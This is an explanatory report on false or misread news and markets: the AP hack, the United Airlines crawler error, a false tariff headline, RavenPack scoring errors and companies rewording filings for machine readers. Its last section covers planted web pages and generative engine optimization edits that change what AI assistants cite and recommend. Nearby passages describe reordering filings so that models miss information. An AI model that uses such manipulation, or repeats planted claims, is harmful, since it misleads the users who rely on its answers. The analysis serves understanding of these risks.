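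Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford argue in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. They studied what commentators said about the crash and found that commentators often conflated programs that mine Twitter for information with programs that trade. The fact that the crash followed the tweet doesn't show that software connected the two without a person in between. For example, a client of Dataminr, one of the companies that scanned Twitter for investors, could have read its first alert and sold. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* reports that Dataminr followed that alert almost immediately with a warning that the news might be wrong, before the AP had announced the hack.

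Karppi and Crawford are right about public data, which shows prices and times but not why anyone traded. Even a complete list of sellers wouldn't show why they sold, because an order looks the same whether a tweet or a falling price prompted it. An investigator would need the selling firm's own records of what its program received and did. As of October 2026, Wang and Saxena knew of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part, and they declined to use the crash to calibrate their own model of market damage. Researchers have learned more about machine misreading from large samples of news stories than from this crash.

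### What did the hackers want?

The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility for the hack. In 2016 US prosecutors announced charges against two alleged members, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists a conspiracy to stage a hoax about a terrorist attack, but not market manipulation. Dardar also faced separate charges of hacking businesses to extort money from them. An official said some of the group's activity sought to harm US economic security, but didn't say whether that included the tweet. A grand jury indicted both men in 2018, when they were still at large, according to KSL's *2 Syrian nationals indicted in pro-Assad hacking scheme*.

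The hackers clearly meant to deceive people, but none of this shows that they expected share prices to fall or traded on the result. Others may have profited by chance. In *Meltdown Moments* (2013), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought it likely that high-frequency traders made money both as prices fell and as they rose, while some investors lost money and couldn't get back in.

### United Airlines, September 2008

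A machine's mistake is much easier to trace in an earlier case. In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. Almost six years later, a link to the story appeared in a list of popular business articles on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper.

In Google's own account, *Update on United Airlines story*, Cohen (2008) wrote that Google's crawler noticed the new link at 1:36 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September, 19 minutes after its previous visit. It fetched the story 19 seconds later. The article had no date, but the page showed the current date at the top, so Google News indexed the story as new. The first reader arrived from Google News about three minutes after that. Google didn't know why the Sun-Sentinel's site had listed the story.

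An employee of a financial information company found the article on Monday while searching the web for recent bankruptcies. At about 10:53 a.m. the employee sent a summary and a link to Bloomberg's service for financial professionals. An attentive reader could have spotted the mistake, because the article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12.

The shares were at $11.85 when the summary went out. They began to plunge at about 10:57 and hit $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close of $12.30. Bloomberg's headline about the article didn't appear until about 11:03, so the early sellers must have reacted to the summary, another copy of the story or the falling price. The shares had recovered to around $8 when NASDAQ halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg posted United's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the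 shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

This timeline comes from Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They wanted to know how long the damage lasted, which meant estimating what the share price would have been without the false story. They used this model:

r(UA) − r = c + β₁(r(M) − r) + β₂(r(A) − r) + β₃(r(O) − r) + e

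Here r(UA) is the return on United's shares over a 15-minute period, and r is the risk-free interest rate. The other returns are for the S&P 500 (M), an index of airline shares around the world (A) and crude oil (O). The constant c and the three β values are estimates from trading between 3 March and 5 September 2008, and e is the part that the other terms don't account for. β₁ was about 1.9, so a 1% rise in the S&P 500 went with a rise of about 1.9% in United's shares if airline shares and oil didn't move.

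To get the counterfactual price, the researchers started from Friday's close. For each later period, they put the actual market, airline and oil returns into the equation, set e to zero and added the predicted return to the running total. This estimate gets less certain as the errors build up. With 26 periods in a trading day, the typical error grows from 1.3% after one period to 1.3% × √78, or about 11.5%, after three days. A price then has to be roughly 20% below the estimate to be more than two standard errors away.

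United's shares stayed that far below the estimate until the end of the third trading session. They averaged 19% below it from Tuesday to Friday of that week, came within one standard error of it in the sixth session and reached it in the seventh. From then until 24 September the average gap was 0.3%, which suggests the model was still working well.

The false story also hurt United's competitors. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 26% to 32% at their lowest points that morning, and they took about a week to recover too. Investors evidently took the reported bankruptcy as bad news for the whole industry, although a rival's bankruptcy can help an airline by removing competition. At their lowest prices, the five companies had lost about $3.5 billion in value.

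Nobody knows why the recovery took so long. Carvalho and colleagues checked whether the shares had become harder to trade, but trading volume was normal or above normal. They also considered a theory that investors had become wary of unreliable information, but the unusually volatile prices it predicted for the following days didn't appear. Because Lehman Brothers collapsed a week after the false story, they added bank shares to the model, but the result barely changed. Their later summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), left the question unanswered.

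The study covers a single accident in a terrible month for financial markets, and its model explains only about 40% of the movement in United's shares. Bad news that affected only US airlines that week could account for some of the slow recovery, but not easily for the initial plunge, which hit all five companies at once.

The United episode is better evidence of machine error than the AP hack, because Google's records show that its crawler gave an old story a new date. But the records don't show whether programs then sold the stock, and Carvalho and colleagues don't identify the sellers.

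### The false tariff headline of April 2025

By 7 April 2025, US markets had been falling for days because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide. Somebody turned this into a headline saying that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

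Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced how the tariff-pause claim spread. Hammer Capital, an X account with roughly 700 followers, posted the headline at 10:11. Two minutes later, Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted it too. Presenters on the business channel CNBC were soon repeating the claim while trying to explain a sudden rally, and the channel put it on screen. Reuters then published a story crediting CNBC. At 10:33 CNBC reported that the White House had called the claim fake news, and Reuters later withdrew its story.

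US stocks swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, NPR reported from Dow Jones data. Prices began to climb at 10:09, before CNBC or Reuters carried the claim and before the first known post on X. Hammer Capital said it had repeated a headline that trading desks started circulating at 10:09. That headline apparently moved prices, and the owner of Walter Bloomberg, who also reported seeing it then, decided it must be credible partly because the market was moving.

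People passed the claim along at most of the known steps. The clearest exception is X's software, which gives paying accounts extra reach, and dozens of those accounts reposted the claim. Trading programs may also have bought on the Reuters headline, since Reuters news goes directly to many of them, but neither Czopek nor NPR reports evidence that they did. The origin of the headline and the motive behind it are still unclear. Whoever wrote Hammer Capital's post predicted a sharp rally, which shows that they expected prices to rise but not that they invented the claim. Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China.

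| | Links that were machines | Links that were people | Still unknown | Intent to move prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | Alert services; programs that followed prices or cancelled orders | The hackers; probably the first sellers | Whether any program sold because of the tweet itself | Deliberate hoax, but no public evidence of a trading motive |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Google's crawler, which misdated the story | The employee who passed it on | Who or what sold first | Apparently an accident |
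| Tariff headline, 2025 | X's ranking software | Account owners, presenters and journalists | Where the headline began; whether programs bought on it | Unknown |

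## How large are the price errors when trading programs misread news?

The price errors are usually tiny. When the news analytics firm RavenPack wrongly told its clients that a story mattered to a company, the share price moved about 0.006% too far on average, and the error seems to have mostly disappeared within two minutes. But that average comes from ordinary news, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters like the 76% fall in United Airlines' shares in 2008.

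### Separating the program from the news

These errors are hard to measure because prices react to news anyway. When a company's shares rise after it announces record profits and RavenPack scores the story highly, the cause could be programs acting on the score or people reading the announcement. The ideal experiment would withhold the scores of some randomly chosen stories and compare how prices moved. Nobody has done that, but RavenPack's own mistakes are a close substitute.

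RavenPack launched a service fast enough for high-speed trading in April 2009 and released improved versions in 2011 and September 2012. It also ran each version on old news going back to February 2004. von Beschwitz and colleagues treated the 2012 version's relevance scores as correct and compared them with the scores clients had originally received. They counted a score of 90 or more as high, which gave them three groups of stories.

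| | Original score | Corrected score | Example | What the share price did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 100 | 100 | Genzyme announces a $2 billion share buyback, May 2010 | Made much of its move within 5 seconds |
| Missed story | 61 | 100 | Associated Banc-Corp reports higher quarterly earnings, April 2009 | Stayed still for 8 seconds and made most of its move after about a minute |
| False alarm | 96 | 20 | SPS Commerce announces that NetSuite has named it partner of the year, May 2012 | NetSuite's shares reacted at once and partly corrected after 30 seconds |

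The 2012 version rates correct alerts and missed stories as equally relevant, so if prices reacted faster to the correct alerts, the original scores were probably the reason. The researchers could also check for hidden differences between the groups by repeating the comparison on news from before April 2009, when nobody could trade on these scores.

The main sample covers April 2009 to September 2012 and contains 321,912 pairings of a Dow Jones Newswire article with a US company. RavenPack had originally missed 7,342 of them, or 2.3%. The researchers left out the first and last 20 minutes of each trading day and any story within 15 minutes of another about the same company. They compared the first five seconds after a story, when only a program could have read it and traded, with the first two minutes, long enough for people to react.

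### Faster reactions and wider spreads

The researchers measured the speed of the price reaction like this:

speed = |r(early)| / (|r(early)| + |r(late)|)

Here r(early) is the return from one second before the story to five seconds after it, and r(late) is the return from five seconds to two minutes after it. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the move counts. Returns this small are usually given in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent. If a share moves 2 basis points early and 8 late, its speed is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%.

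| | Average | Correct alerts compared with missed stories | Same comparison before April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of price reaction | 13.2% | 1.3 percentage points higher | No difference |
| Share of two-minute trading volume in the first 5 seconds | 5.8% | 0.5 percentage points higher | No difference |
| 5-second price move in the direction of the story's tone | 0.60 basis points | 0.45 basis points larger | 0.11 larger, not statistically significant |

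RavenPack's scores sped up the price reaction by about a tenth and made prices follow its tone scores more closely. For stories that both versions scored highly, the share of the two-minute price move that came in the first 10 seconds rose from 28.4% before the launch to 35.7% after it. That rise overstates the effect of the scores because high-speed trading was also growing for other reasons.

The scores also made shares more expensive to trade for a few seconds. One measure was the effective spread, the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best buying and selling offers. The researchers divided the spread just after the story by the sum of that spread and an earlier one, so a result of 0.5 means no change. The result was 0.013 higher for correct alerts than for missed stories. If the spread would otherwise have stayed the same, that is a widening of about 5%. Traders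 without the scores probably withdrew their offers after a story came out because they didn't want to trade with somebody who already knew what it meant.

### The cost of a false alarm

Those results mostly describe RavenPack working properly. To measure the effect of its mistakes, the researchers compared 20,588 false alarms from before and after the launch, since the scores couldn't have affected anyone's trading before it. In the first five seconds, prices moved 0.56 basis points further in the direction of the story's tone after the launch than before it, or about a quarter of a cent on a $50 share.

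Over the rest of the two minutes, prices moved back by 0.66 basis points, but this isn't statistically significant, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. In the average price path, the reversal starts after about 30 seconds, roughly when a fast human reader could have responded. In the published version of the paper (2020), von Beschwitz and colleagues also describe the distortions as small and quickly corrected.

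The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on missed stories. Even before the launch, false alarms moved prices more than other low-relevance stories did, so the study had no fair comparison group from the same years. Programs unrelated to RavenPack may also have become faster after 2009, which would make RavenPack's mistakes look more harmful than they were. However, the study covers only one provider, and the combined effect of all news-reading programs is probably larger.

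The average price error is too small to offer much profit. A gain of 0.56 basis points on a $1 million position is $56, while a one-cent spread on a $45 share costs 2.2 basis points. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a summary from a professional body for investment analysts, suggests that a more accurate program could make a lot of money in the 30 seconds before prices correct. To do so, the program would need to pick out the few mistakes that move prices much further than average.

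### Press releases and reliable scores

RavenPack's scores mattered most for press releases, which Dow Jones carried word for word, and much less for stories by its own reporters. In the 2018 version of their paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues explained this by saying that press releases are timelier and easier for algorithms to interpret. In the 2020 version, they instead attributed it to RavenPack's particular skill at "seeing through" the releases' positive spin. Both explanations could be true. If the second is, cheerful wording alone didn't usually fool the software, at least in the years before 2012.

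Traders also seem to have learned how far to trust the scores. For each industry, the researchers calculated how well RavenPack's tone scores had predicted two-minute price moves over the previous six months. When an industry's record was one standard deviation better, the scores' effect on five-second returns was 57% larger with the market divided into 12 industries, and about 100% larger with 30. The researchers couldn't tell whether the programs adjusted themselves or people adjusted them.

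This learning should limit the damage from a scorer that is often wrong. It could also make an occasional false score more harmful, because traders rely most on scores in industries where past scores have been right.

### When the news itself is false or old

RavenPack's false alarms were real stories that it scored incorrectly, so anyone who opened the article could see the mistake. Reading a false story doesn't reveal the error in the same way.

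The best-known false financial articles were paid promotions. According to Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News*, the SEC charged 27 companies and individuals over schemes in which public companies paid through intermediaries for flattering articles on investing websites. In more than 250 of the articles, the writers falsely stated that the companies hadn't paid them.

In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) found that articles from an undercover SEC investigation increased both share prices and trading by individual investors. An earlier draft, *Fake News*, reported that the price effect was temporary for small companies and absent for large ones. Exposure of the fraud led individual investors to trade less on all news on the sites involved, including legitimate news, and volume in small companies' shares fell by 23.5%.

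*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* reached a different conclusion about prices. It also used an SEC crackdown on stock promotion, this time with data from the website Seeking Alpha. Fake articles attracted more attention than legitimate ones, but the market appeared to price them correctly. So it isn't certain that these articles distorted prices at all, and if they did, the effect was probably confined to small companies. The study found no sign that commenters could spot the fakes, and the site's editors were only slightly better, but machine learning software could identify them from their language. Fraudsters who knew about such software might write differently.

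The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a study of 125,475 articles from Seeking Alpha and similar sites. It found that fake articles became more common in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty about the company is highest, and stopped having an effect once the results came out.

Accurate but old news can also move prices. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how closely each story resembled the previous ten about the same company. Share prices reacted less to stale stories, but part of that reaction reversed over the following week, which suggests that some investors had mistaken old news for new.

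Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, found that old news is most often mistaken for new when a story combines facts from several earlier ones. They gave 41 finance professionals 10 seconds per headline to rate its novelty on a seven-point scale. Headlines with new information averaged 4.52, recombinations of old headlines 3.03 and plain reprints 2.61, although the recombinations and reprints contained equal shares of old words.

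They then analysed 17 million articles published on Bloomberg's terminals between 2000 and 2014. They counted an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words appeared in the five most similar articles about the company from the previous three days. They called an old article a reprint if a single earlier article contained at least 80% of those repeated words, and a recombination otherwise. When recombinations replaced reprints in 10% of a company's news for the day, the next day's price move was 13 basis points larger on average, and these moves were more likely to reverse later. The difference was undetectable in 2001 but reached 18 basis points by 2014, even as the market got better at ignoring old news in general.

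The 13 basis points cover a whole day of trading by both people and programs, so they are not directly comparable with RavenPack's 0.56. Still, the result suggests a weakness in simple novelty filters. A program that compares each story only with its closest predecessor will catch reprints but may miss stories that recombine earlier ones.

Newer programs can compare meanings instead of matching words or templates. Blockworks' *The new math of new news* describes a study that used an LLM to turn news articles about major US stocks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the articles have similar meanings. Software like this might not have confused NetSuite with the company that won its award. But if many traders used the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once.

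### What turns a small error into a large one

The RavenPack study capped every return at 2% in either direction to stop extreme cases from dominating the averages, so it was not suited to finding rare, large errors. A false alarm that briefly halved a share price would have counted as a 2% fall. The averages also don't show how uneven the errors are. If one false alarm in a hundred moved a share by 56 basis points and the rest did nothing, the average would still be 0.56 basis points.

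A misread story can cause a crash only if it implies a big change in the company's value. Investors have little reason to revalue NetSuite because it gave a partner an award, but a bankruptcy can leave shareholders with nothing. The mistake also has to be hard to spot quickly. People could correct RavenPack's false alarms within seconds by reading the article, whereas the old report about United described a real bankruptcy and had no date of its own.

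Enough traders must then act on the story, or on the falling price, before anyone corrects it. Their trades will move the price further if other traders have withdrawn their offers. Spreads widen after RavenPack's alerts, which suggests that some traders withdraw offers even on ordinary news. Small companies are more exposed because fewer people trade their shares and there is less reliable information about them.

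Large price errors can occur without trading programs or false stories. Fedyk and Hodson cite a front-page New York Times article from May 1998 that largely repeated information published five months earlier. The share price of the company it covered rose by 330%.

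## Do companies reword their reports for machine readers?

Some US companies probably reword their reports for machine readers, but the measured changes are small. In 2011, two finance professors published a list of words for software to count as negative. Over the next few years, companies whose reports had many automated downloads cut those words more than other companies did. Even a sixfold difference in downloads was associated with a gap of only about nine words in 10,000. Choosing milder words is generally lawful as long as the report stays accurate.

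Most of the evidence comes from *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a study of 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016.

### Counting the machine readers

Public companies in the US file their reports with the SEC, which posts them on its EDGAR website. Until June 2017, the SEC released logs showing the network address behind each download. The researchers treated an address as a machine if it downloaded more than 50 companies' reports in one day, and they also counted downloads labeled in the logs as coming from web crawlers. They included only downloads in a report's first week. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

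A company writes its report before anyone downloads it, so any rewording for machines would depend on how many machine readers it expects. The researchers estimated this from the average number of machine downloads of the company's reports over the previous four quarters. They used the logarithm of that average, so a doubling of downloads counts the same at any starting level.

A download doesn't prove that a trading program read the report. The researchers traced some of the busiest addresses to investors, and five of the top ten were quantitative hedge funds, which trade on computer models. The first trade in the profitable direction also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher. But the top 20 investors made only about 2.5 million downloads over the 13 years, less than 2% of the machine total for 2016 alone. The rest could have come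 from data suppliers, funds the researchers couldn't trace, or academics who never trade.

Cao and colleagues therefore added two measures based on a company's shareholders. One is the share of its stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other is the supply of people with computing degrees in the states where its investors are headquartered. Most investors chose those locations long before AI mattered to them, so the second measure is unlikely to reflect how a particular company writes.

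### Reports that software can parse

The researchers first scored each report's formatting. They measured how easily a program could separate tables from text, extract numbers, and identify a table's rows and columns. They also checked whether the report relied on outside exhibits and how many of its characters were standard. They averaged the five scores to measure the report's machine readability.

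Cao and colleagues give two examples of reports that look similar to a person using a browser. A 2005 report by the restaurant company Applebee's scored badly because it didn't mark where its first table began and ended, and it referred to more than ten external files. A 2012 report by Bank of Hawaii tagged every row and cell.

When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Downloads by people had no such link with readability. An SEC rule phased in between 2009 and 2011 explains some of the improvement over time, because it required financial statements in a machine-readable format. But readability rose fastest before 2008. Better formatting also helps honest readers, so the more interesting question is whether companies changed their words.

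### The 2011 word list

The simplest way for software to judge tone is to count negative words. Researchers long did this with a Harvard dictionary of general English, but Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the words it lists as negative, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in a financial report. They published their own list in 2011, and it became the standard one for software.

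If companies were writing for programs, those with many machine readers should have cut the Loughran-McDonald words after 2011 without making a similar cut in Harvard words. The researchers tested this with a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

N = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + δO + γC + firm + year + e

N is the number of negative words per 100 words. M is the logarithm of expected machine downloads, and O is the same for other downloads. Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010, with 2011 left out. C stands for company characteristics such as size and profitability. The firm and year terms remove lasting differences between companies and changes that affected all of them, and e is the error. β₂ is the link between machine downloads and negative words before 2011, and β₁ is how much that link changed afterwards.

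| Negative words counted | Average per 100 words | β₁ | Change for one standard deviation more machine downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald list | 1.63 | −0.050 | 0.09 fewer per 100 words |
| Harvard dictionary | 4.04 | +0.029 | 0.05 more per 100 words |
| First minus second | −2.41 | −0.079 | 0.14 lower |

All three estimates are statistically significant. The fall in Loughran-McDonald words is about 5% of the average. The small rise in Harvard words would make sense if companies replaced Loughran-McDonald words with synonyms that are only in the older Harvard dictionary.

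One standard deviation is a very large gap here, almost six times as many downloads. This is mostly because downloads grew over time, and the year and company characteristics together account for about 92% of the variation. Between similar companies in the same year, a more typical gap is about 1.6 times as many downloads, which implies only two or three fewer listed words in 10,000.

The timing fits the theory well. The third of reports with the most expected machine downloads and the third with the fewest followed the same trend until 2011, then separated. Companies with more machine readers also cut words from Loughran and McDonald's lists for lawsuits, uncertainty, strong commitment (such as "must"), and weak commitment (such as "could"). The fall in negative words was smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where a misleading phrase could be expensive. It was larger for companies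 about to raise money, though the evidence for this is weaker.

### A passage scored twice

The invented passage below shows how rewording changes the counts. It uses words whose status Cao and colleagues report, and packs them far more densely than a real report would.

| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Revenue declined in the second half of the year after the closure of our Ohio plant. The restructuring also gave us a larger pension liability. | Revenue was lower in the second half of the year after production ended at our Ohio plant. The change gave us a larger pension liability. |
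| Loughran-McDonald words | "declined", "closure", "restructuring": 3 of 25, or 12% | None |
| Harvard-only words | "liability": 1 of 25, or 4% | "liability": 1 of 25, or 4% |

Both versions give an investor the same bad news, but a program that counts negative words from the Loughran-McDonald list rates the first as extremely negative and the second as not negative at all.

### BERT and executives' voices

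The 2023 published version of Cao and colleagues' study includes a second test, based on Google's release of the language model BERT in 2018. BERT accounts for word order and context, so it can classify whole sentences. The researchers used a version trained on financial text to find negative sentences in the part of the annual report where managers discuss results. After 2018, the share of negative sentences fell more in companies with more AI-equipped shareholders.

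This test is much weaker than the first. The data end in 2019 and the researchers left out 2018, so they have only one year of data from after BERT's release. BERT also came without a list of words for companies to avoid. The finance version of BERT used for scoring comes from a 2020 paper, so companies are unlikely to have tested their 2019 drafts on it.

The study also covered 43,462 recordings of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts and investors. Software rated how positive and how excited the voices sounded. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, voices were 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after adjusting for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. The link with excitement was much weaker. However, this part of the study has no before-and-after comparison, so companies that attract quantitative funds may simply have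 more polished speakers. Downloads of written reports also don't show whether anyone ran voice software on the calls.

### Were machines the reason?

Companies were also recovering from the financial crisis around 2011, and a company with fewer restructurings would use the word less. Among the words that only the Loughran-McDonald list counts as negative, "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" fell by the largest percentages, and all three often describe real events. The year terms remove any recovery that all companies shared, but companies with many machine readers might have recovered faster. The result held when the researchers accounted for restructurings, restatements and forced departures of chief executives. That rules out the most obvious version of this explanation, though other kinds of bad news may also have become rarer.

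The start date is somewhat imprecise because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009. Early adopters would have changed their wording before the official start, which should make the measured effect too small. There can't have been many of them, since other researchers had cited the paper only ten times before 2011.

A harder objection is that a manager who wanted to please human analysts would avoid many of the same words, because the new list is also a better guide to what people in finance find negative. The model controls for other downloads, but the funds that run download programs also employ skilled analysts who read reports themselves. The study therefore shows that companies with many machine readers changed their wording, but leaves some doubt about which readers they changed it for.

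There is some direct evidence that companies choose their words with machine readers in mind. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that trading programs might pick up. But Man Group uses AI in its own trading, so Ellis knew more about these programs than most executives. Cao and colleagues also mention reports of investor relations departments testing drafts on software.

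### Did the rewording mislead anyone?

Nobody has shown that the rewording made the scores less accurate. Some rewording only corrects a word counter's mistakes, such as counting "late" in "late 2014" or "termination" in a lease's termination date as negative. Removing those words makes the score more accurate, while rewording the Ohio passage makes it less accurate because the bad news is still there. The study can't tell which kind of rewording companies did because it counts words without comparing what the sentences meant.

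If rewording had made the scores less informative, they should have become worse at predicting share returns. They did become worse after 2011, but that also commonly happens once investors start using a published trading signal. The researchers didn't test whether rewording led to wrong prices. Traders may also have adjusted for the rewording, as RavenPack's software seems to have done with the cheerful tone of press releases.

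### Writing for LLMs

Advice on writing for AI readers is now easy to find. George Mason University's *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an article in which two of the university's accounting professors tell managers to "twice-groom" public information, and Everything PR News' *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) recommends consistent names and specific descriptions of risks. There is less evidence that companies follow such advice. The D&O Diary (2025) reports Professor Bar-Hava's view that the most innovative companies already write for machines. That view is based on the tone of 108 management discussions from 27 large US firms, and tone alone can't show that the companies were writing for machines.

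Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models will miss unwelcome information, but names none of them. Its main evidence is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, where students reorder an annual report without rewriting it. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, so moving a section can change their answers. Other students then try to undo the bias. The exercise shows that the method is feasible but doesn't show how many companies use it.

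Swapping single words probably works less well on an LLM than on a word counter. The reworded Ohio passage still reports lower revenue and the end of production, and an LLM can recognise both as bad news. *Portfolio Construction with News Sentiment* cites a 2020 comparison in which the Loughran-McDonald word list classified financial sentiment with about 65% accuracy, while transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and today's LLMs, scored around 30% higher.

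More thorough rewording can still change how a machine rates a text. In one example from *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), an LLM's paraphrase of a news item moved a sentiment program's rating from mostly negative to slightly positive. A single news item doesn't show how often this would happen with company reports. A company would also need favorable ratings from several models at once, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) finds that LLM-based measures of the same text diverge. A manager could look up every word to avoid in the 2011 list, but the nearest equivalent with LLMs is to try drafts on several models and hope that investors use similar models and instructions.

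AI writing tools are also making it harder to tell whether a company chose its wording to influence machine readers. Nearly 60% of investor relations staff in a 2025 survey used AI in their work, according to CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks after early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. This text was more positive and less uncertain on average. A company that uses an LLM to edit a script could therefore end up with a more positive tone without intending to influence machine readers.

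Companies can also respond by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, companies whose information was processed more heavily by AI cut back on voluntary disclosure. The study's explanation is that investors trust borderline disclosures less when an AI system may have garbled them, and that AI errors make it harder to notice when a company is deliberately withholding information. Investors processed information faster after the launch, but the study found no evidence that its overall quality improved.

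## How does planted web content change what an AI assistant says?

A planted page can change an assistant's answer if the assistant's search finds the page and the model accepts its claims. On an obscure subject, one page can be enough. In February 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated claims from a journalist's invented article within a day. On ordinary subjects, the page has to compete with genuine ones. When researchers put false pages directly into the search results, assistants recommended the planted product in 0% to 31% of answers, depending on the model. It's much less clear how often such pages get into real search results, or how many people they have misled.

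### From question to answer

An assistant first decides whether to search the web. Martinez's (2026) survey of research in this area, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, describes a small set of Swiss queries for which ChatGPT skipped the search 57.8% of the time. A newly planted page can't affect answers given without a search.

When an assistant searches the web, the number of queries it writes depends on the model. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the searches behind more than 4,000 ChatGPT answers. In its fast mode, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.45 queries per answer and never used the user's exact words. A slower "thinking" version of GPT-5.4 averaged almost 12. A page is therefore more likely to be retrieved if it fits the subject in general and not just one wording of the question.

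The retrieved pages also vary widely when the same question is repeated. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 each question 20 times, and 44.5% of the pages it retrieved turned up only once, while 7.7% turned up at least 14 times. The same websites came back more reliably than the same pages, so a page should be retrieved more often if it is on a site that the search already favours.

According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. A page that several searches returned had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. At equal rank, ChatGPT favoured shorter pages and companies' own pages over lists, comparisons and Reddit threads, but rank mattered far more than anything on the page.

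The model may receive the whole page or only a snippet, the short extract a search engine shows under a link. Longer snippets seem more likely to be cited. In the GPT-5.5 data, 16.9% of cited snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of uncited ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the kinds of sites that have long snippets.

Finally, the model writes the answer, often with more confidence than its sources justify, and it can present a seller's claim as its own advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that when ChatGPT named a product, it called one the best in 73% of answers and used the first person in 79%. For Gemini, the figures were 43% and 7%.

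Martinez combines the steps into one formula:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

Suppose an assistant always searches, retrieves a certain page 20% of the time and cites it in 30% of those cases, so the page's overall citation rate is 6%. If a rewrite of the page raises the citation rate after retrieval to 40% but cuts retrieval to 14%, the overall rate falls to 5.6%. The rewrite would still look like a success in an experiment that gives the page directly to the model, because that experiment leaves out retrieval.

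### The original GEO experiment

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimization (GEO) in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and the text of the top five Google results for each, and ran their main test on 1,000 of the questions. For each question, they picked one of the five pages at random and had an LLM edit it in nine ways. They then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo all five pages and had it write an answer with citations.

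They measured a page's visibility like this:

V = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and the lower sum covers every sentence in the answer. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. Earlier sentences count for more because people are more likely to read them. In a ten-sentence answer, the last sentence counts about 41% as much as the first. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages' shares added up to 100.

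| Edit | Visibility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

Keyword stuffing, a long-standing web spam technique, reduced visibility. Quotations also raised visibility the most by this measure, from 24.1 to 29.1, in a smaller test on the commercial search engine Perplexity.

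As Martinez points out, the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" describes a page's share of an answer when the model already has the page. It doesn't measure whether a search would find the page or whether anyone would click on it, though marketers often quote it as if it were a promise of higher rankings in ChatGPT. The experiment also didn't strictly require the added statistics and references to be true.

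A page can gain visibility only if others lose it, because the shares always add up to 100%. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages at once, the visibility of the fifth-ranked page rose by 115.1% and that of the first-ranked page fell by 30.3%.

### Later tests of GEO

Most of the simple edits have done poorly in testing. Martinez describes a 2025 benchmark, C-SEO Bench, that tested a range of methods across six subject areas and two tasks. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and area showed a significant gain, and none was in question answering. The gains also shrank as more competing pages used the same method.

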